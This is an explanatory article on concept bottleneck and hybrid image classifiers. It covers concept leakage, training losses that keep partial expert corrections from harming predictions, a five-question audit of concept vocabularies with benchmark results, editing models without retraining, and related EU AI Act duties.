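Suppose black wings and black tails nearly always occur together, and the encoder misses both on a photograph of a crow. The head gives "crow" a probability of 0.3. If an expert corrects only the wings, the head receives a combination that was rare in training, and the probability drops to 0.1. Correcting the tail as well raises it to 0.9. The intervention loss for this image is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, even though correcting the wings alone makes the prediction worse.

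Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises every step that makes the label loss worse. If $\ell_S$ is the label loss for an image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct, it is

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right]$$

The first correction raises the loss for the crow from 1.20 to 2.30, so the penalty is 1.10. The second correction lowers the loss and adds no penalty.

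There are too many possible steps to check, so the training procedure samples a few for each batch of images. It first draws the number of concepts that are already correct, then randomly picks those concepts and the next one to correct. The penalty can change only the side channel and the head, because the model could otherwise reduce it by distorting its concept predictions.

The researchers first tested this on simulated data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen unnamed ones. They trained 10,500 models and tried all 120 orders in which an expert could correct the five concepts. Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. The intervention loss made full correction beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. On its own, the monotonic loss prevented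 harm from full correction less effectively than the intervention loss did. At moderate weights, the two losses changed label accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

As the label came to depend more on unnamed concepts, full correction caused more harm and a larger share of correction orders were harmful, but the largest harm from partial correction did not increase.

They then trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, using labels for individual photographs and a side channel of 32 units. Without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198 nats. With the intervention loss, correcting them lowered the label loss by 0.0019 nats. The next table shows the effect of adding the monotonic loss, based on 512 random orders of correction.

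| Training | Largest partial harm | Orders with harm along the way | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention loss | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Both losses | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Models with neither loss were 77.9% accurate, so the extra training did not reduce label accuracy. It did raise the mean squared error of the concept predictions somewhat, from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.156 with the intervention loss and 0.146 with both. Both partial and full correction also did more harm when the concept set left more uncertainty about the species.

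The 91.2% figure overstates the problem, because the test counts any rise in average loss above $10^{-8}$ nats. A rise of 0.0054 nats means the probability of the correct species typically falls by about 0.5%. But these are averages over the test photographs, so a correction could harm an individual prediction much more.

The benefit of correction was just as small. With the intervention loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019 nats, so these models seem to have made little use of the corrected values. A model that ignored its concepts would show zero harm in every order and zero monotonic loss. Low harm is therefore reassuring only if corrections also noticeably improve predictions.

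All the corrections used recorded values in random order. Verghese and colleagues point out that real users would choose which concepts to check and that some of the random combinations may be implausible.

### Facts and definitions

In experiments, several leaky models improve when people correct their concepts, so leakage does not always spoil corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's own later work with Verghese and colleagues shows that the intervention loss does not make every partial correction safe. Both sides agree that concept embedding models leak.

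Other factual questions remain open, such as how much a well-trained hybrid model depends on its free units and whether those units contain shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to rebut the safety concerns about leakage.

Researchers disagree about whether concept embedding models are interpretable mostly because they define the word differently. Parisini and colleagues consider a model less interpretable when its predictions depend on anything beyond the values of its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. The position paper therefore relies on concept accuracy, response to corrections and the head's weights, and argues that most claims that leakage reduces interpretability are unfalsifiable.

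Researchers can test the stricter meaning, however, by checking whether the displayed concepts are enough to reconstruct a model's predictions. Saralajew and colleagues found that they are not for concept embedding models on CUB. By this standard, the bottleneck with 22 concepts is interpretable and the hybrid model is not. By Espinosa Zarlenga's measures, the hybrid model is about as interpretable and far more accurate. A doctor who wants a better prediction after correcting a finding may reasonably prefer the hybrid model, while an auditor who must establish why a model refused a loan needs the stricter standard.

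## How can a concept vocabulary be audited and kept in order?

To remove leakage or make it benign, developers first need to know what their concept vocabulary lacks. The tests from earlier sections can form an audit of five questions. The first two need only labelled data, so developers can answer them before training a concept model.

| Question | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vocabulary complete? | Train heads on the true concepts and compare them with an unrestricted network | Even flexible heads are much less accurate |
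| Do annotators agree on each definition? | Have two people label the same images separately | Agreement is little better than chance |
| Does each unit track its name? | Cover the concept's region, then other regions | The unit responds about equally to both |
| Does anything leak? | Compare label accuracy from predicted and true concepts, and compute leakage scores | Predicted concepts do better than true ones |
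| Do partial corrections help? | Correct concepts one at a time, in several orders | Label predictions get worse along the way |

### A gap of 15 points

Suppose a linear head trained on the true concepts labels 78% of new images correctly, the full concept model 93%, and an unrestricted network 94%. Out of every 1,000 images, the concept model gets at least 150 right that the head with true concepts gets wrong. This gap doesn't show up if the concept model is compared only with the unrestricted network, because their label accuracy differs by just one point.

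The unrestricted network's 94% rules out the explanation that the images don't contain enough information. The remaining explanations are that the vocabulary is incomplete, the linear head is too simple for the true rule, or the recorded concept values contain errors. If those errors are random, an encoder can average them out and describe the images more accurately than its training labels do.

The next test is to train more flexible heads on the same true concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and the best possible head predicts the most common label for each. With a hundred concepts, a flexible head can memorise rare combinations, so only its accuracy on new images is informative.

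If the flexible heads reach about 93%, the vocabulary is adequate and the linear head was too simple. If they stay near 78%, the developer can have experts relabel a sample of images. Better accuracy with the new labels would suggest annotation errors, and no improvement would suggest a missing concept. If the flexible heads land in between, at 86% for example, that suggests the linear head's simplicity explains only about half the gap.

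If no head can exceed 78% accuracy with the true concepts, then correcting every concept in a standard bottleneck with 93% accuracy must lower its accuracy to 78% or less. To find the missing concept, an expert can compare images that have the same true concepts but different labels and describe what distinguishes them.

Sometimes nobody can name the difference, or labeling it is too expensive. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task is then unsuitable for a concept-based approach with that dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga would instead let the missing information through in a form that remains after concepts are corrected. Side channels are another option, but Parisini and colleagues note that there is still no general framework for interpreting their contents and safely turning them into concepts, a gap that matters most in high-risk uses.

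### Design choices after the first test

Parisini and colleagues' guidelines start with this comparison of heads. The developer next chooses an encoding that carries no more information than the concepts, so logits suit continuous measurements better than they suit yes-or-no concepts. The developer then uses the leakage scores to choose the concept weight $\lambda$. Parisini and colleagues accept that the remaining leakage may be tolerable in some uses.

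They also recommend computing the scores for each concept separately, because leakage varies between concepts. In two models with different overall leakage, one concept leaked about equally, while the leakage of others differed greatly. A doctor could not tell from an average over the vocabulary which findings are risky to correct.

### Do annotators agree?

Raw agreement is misleading for rare concepts. Suppose two radiologists each mark a finding as present in 50 of 1,000 x-rays, but only 10 of these are the same x-rays. They disagree on 80 images, so they agree on 92%. If they had marked 50 x-rays at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

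$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is 0.16, the concept's definition probably needs rewriting before anyone labels more images.

The definition also has to cover cases where the annotator can't tell. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that CUB has a "not visible" category, and that the chest x-ray dataset CheXpert has findings the radiologist's report did not mention. Neither means that the feature or finding is absent. They checked the ten datasets that concept researchers use most and found at least one fault in each. Eight have subjective concepts, including CheXpert and all three skin-lesion datasets.

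### Testing a vocabulary without concept labels

Developers who take their concepts from a language model have no true concept values to train a head on. Tapli and colleagues offer a test for this case that also works before training. It standardises the scores that CLIP or a similar vision-language model gives the concept names for an image, keeps the 100 highest, converts these into shares that add up to 1, and computes their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. Entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, when all 100 match equally well.

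The table shows the average entropy per image. GPT-3 supplied the relevant concepts for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365, and human annotators supplied them for CUB.

| Vocabulary | ImageNet, 100 classes | Places365 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 3.08 | 4.31 |
| Terms from Roman law | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The test ranks the vocabularies correctly on all three datasets, but the margin on CUB is small. The bird features there have an entropy of 4.31, equivalent to 74 equally matching concepts, while the Roman law terms are equivalent to 89. A developer who saw only the score for the bird features might reject them, even though they are genuine. Tapli and colleagues accept that no single threshold works everywhere and that developers must repeat the test for each vision-language model.

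A second version averages the scores over all images of a class before computing the entropy, which shows whether concepts stand out for particular classes. Neither version measures completeness, because a vocabulary could do well on both and still lack the one concept that separates two classes.

### Benchmarks with a known rule

On real datasets, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the vocabulary, the annotations or the model. Skirzyński and colleagues' synthetic benchmarks let researchers change one of these at a time.

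Their decision-support benchmark uses the fictional robots described earlier. The training images included only six of the ten foot types, while the test images included all ten. One vocabulary contained the concepts in the true rule, such as whether the feet are pointed. Another contained what annotators would list after looking at the training images, so it had a concept for each of the six foot types instead of one for the general shape. A third used the same list with labels from CLIP. The table shows the label accuracy of a bottleneck model with each vocabulary. An unrestricted network reached 88%.

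| Vocabulary | No corrections | Up to one correction | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts seen in training images | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |

A single correction produced nearly all of the gain with the right vocabulary. With the second vocabulary, the model remained less accurate than the unrestricted network even after every correction. Two-fifths of the test robots had an unfamiliar type of foot, for which all six foot concepts are false. The corrected model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

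Passing extra information to the head did not solve the problem. In a concept embedding model, a classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30–90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that a head trained on familiar feet could not use.

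The audit should test partial corrections as well as full correction, because a few corrections can lower accuracy even when full correction does not. With the second vocabulary, a probabilistic model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.7% after up to one correction and to 83.3% after up to three, then returned to 86.1% after all of them.

For the vocabulary labelled by CLIP, the researchers rounded the model's concept predictions to 0 or 1. Rounding corrects no errors, yet accuracy fell by about as much as when they substituted the true values. They conclude that the model relied on information leaked through the exact scores. The test is cheap because it needs no expert. However, a head trained on continuous scores may also perform poorly on zeros and ones for reasons other than leakage.

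### Automating routine checks

In the automation benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards. Each board has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and is valid only if all 27 hold. The model labels the boards for which its confidence is high, subject to a target of 99% accuracy, and defers the rest. A person then verifies some concepts on the deferred boards. The work saved is the share of boards the model labels minus the average share of concepts the person checks.

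On clear images, a standard bottleneck saved 79.8% of the work without any help, compared with 2.6% for an unrestricted network. Checking up to three concepts per deferred board raised this to 81.9%, but checking all the uncertain ones lowered it to 74.5%. The extra checks added more work than they saved because the head's predictions often remained uncertain for boards that break only a few rules.

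On blurred images, the work saved without help fell to 58.8%, although each concept prediction was only a few points less accurate. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among a board's 27 concepts is $1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per concept. An error rate of 1% produces at least one error on 24% of boards, and a rate of 3% does so on 56%. High per-concept accuracy can therefore still be too low for a long checklist.

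Skirzyński and colleagues expect this result to hold for document checks that use the same all-or-nothing rule. They warn that the absolute figures may be too optimistic for real data and that a good score does not show a model is safe to deploy.

### Adding, splitting, merging and removing concepts

To add a concept, developers have to label it in the training images, then train the encoder to predict it and the head to use it. Before this training, they can run the flexible-head test with the new labels included. If accuracy from the true concepts doesn't rise, the new concept hasn't supplied the missing information.

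Splitting a concept into more specific ones can make it easier to label, but new cases may fit none of them, as happened with the robots' feet. Keeping the general concept alongside the specific ones avoids this, because an unfamiliar type of pointed foot can still be labelled as pointed.

Merging replaces two or more concepts with one. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for breast imaging, once had separate terms for oval and lobular masses. Its 2013 edition dropped "lobular" and widened "oval" to include masses with two or three gentle undulations. A merger may improve agreement between annotators, but it cannot add information about the label. Comparing heads trained on the true concepts before and after the merger shows whether the lost distinction helped predict the label.

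Other units may still encode a concept after it is deleted. A lender that deletes "gender" from a loan model should therefore test how well a classifier can recover gender from the remaining concept predictions. If this classifier does better than one given the true values of the same concepts, the units leak gender. If both do well, the remaining concepts themselves reveal gender, and removing leakage will not prevent that.

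### Updating a model without retraining it

Retraining after every change can take hours. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the retrained model directly from the existing one. Training ends where the slope of the loss is roughly zero. Deleting a concept or correcting labels changes the loss, so the slope at the old weights $\theta$ is no longer zero. The method uses this slope and the curvature of the loss, $H$, to estimate the new minimum in one step:

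$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $(\theta-1)^2 + (\theta-3)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 2$. If the second term came from a faulty label, deleting it leaves a loss with a slope of 2 and a curvature of 2 at the old weight. A Newton step then gives $2 - 2/2 = 1$, which is exactly where the remaining loss is lowest. For a neural network, the step gives only an approximate answer, and the curvature matrix is too large to compute in full, so Hu and colleagues approximate it.

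Deleting a concept also changes the size of the network. The method therefore keeps the concept's position but fixes its output at zero while it updates the encoder and then the head, and only then removes the position. This relies on a linear head, in which an input of zero contributes nothing.

The table shows the results of deleting one randomly chosen knee finding, or ten bird concepts.

| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, edited | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, edited |
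|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays (OAI) | 0.845 | 0.840 | 259 | 2.4 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87 | 0.6 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.378 | 0.376 | 356 | 2.5 |

Editing took less than 1% of the retraining time. Correcting concept labels gave similar results. On the knee x-rays, with one concept label changed in 3% of the examples, F1 was 0.881 after editing and 0.883 after retraining.

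The method can also partly erase training images, for instance when a patient withdraws consent. Hu and colleagues used a score that estimates whether an image was part of the training data. For 200 deleted images, the average score fell from 0.0635 to 0.0521, while images the model had never trained on averaged 0.0495. About a fifth of the original difference between the two groups remained.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested repeated edits in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They corrupted 10% of the bird data and repaired it over ten rounds, each time editing the model from the previous round. For concept-level edits, the edited model stayed somewhat less accurate than a retrained one, but the gap did not grow. They also added new training images successfully.

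Both papers state that the method extends directly to adding concepts, but they test only removal. Adding is probably harder, because the new unit has no trained weights to start from and a one-step estimate works best for small changes. The papers mainly measure F1 and running time, which don't show whether an edit changes leakage or the effect of corrections. Even a perfect edit would only reproduce the retrained model, including any leakage. For now, retraining is the safer way to add, split or merge concepts.

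### Who may change the vocabulary?

A change that looks harmless to an expert can make a model benefit less from concept corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who requires that having knees never count against one type of robot. The true rule gives knees a negative weight, so the constraint set the weight to zero. Before corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the original, because the encoder could only guess whether a robot had knees. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the original. The change would have passed an ordinary accuracy check, so developers should repeat the whole audit after each change, including the test with corrected concepts.

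People and models should also be tested before they are allowed to correct concepts. In the same benchmark, a simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers gave the bottleneck 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's answers gave it only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Whoever approves a corrector should therefore check its accuracy on each concept, not just the average.

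A useful record of each concept contains its definition, the labelling rule, examples of difficult cases, and who approved each change and when. The record should also link every model to the version of the vocabulary used to train it. Otherwise, someone comparing breast scans from before and after 2013 could mistake the wider definition of "oval" adopted that year for a change in patients. Retired concepts can be handled as they are in SNOMED CT, an international clinical terminology, which marks their codes as inactive instead of deleting them and usually links them to replacements, so old records stay readable.

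### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty for high-risk systems. Its data governance rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, cover annotation, labelling and updating, as well as assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure". Concept labels used in training are annotations, and a written definition states what they are supposed to measure, though the article does not prescribe how to build a concept vocabulary.

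Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Editable concepts could support this, but a correction that makes predictions worse would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so a loan model could face these duties eight months before a knee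 x-ray model.

Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.
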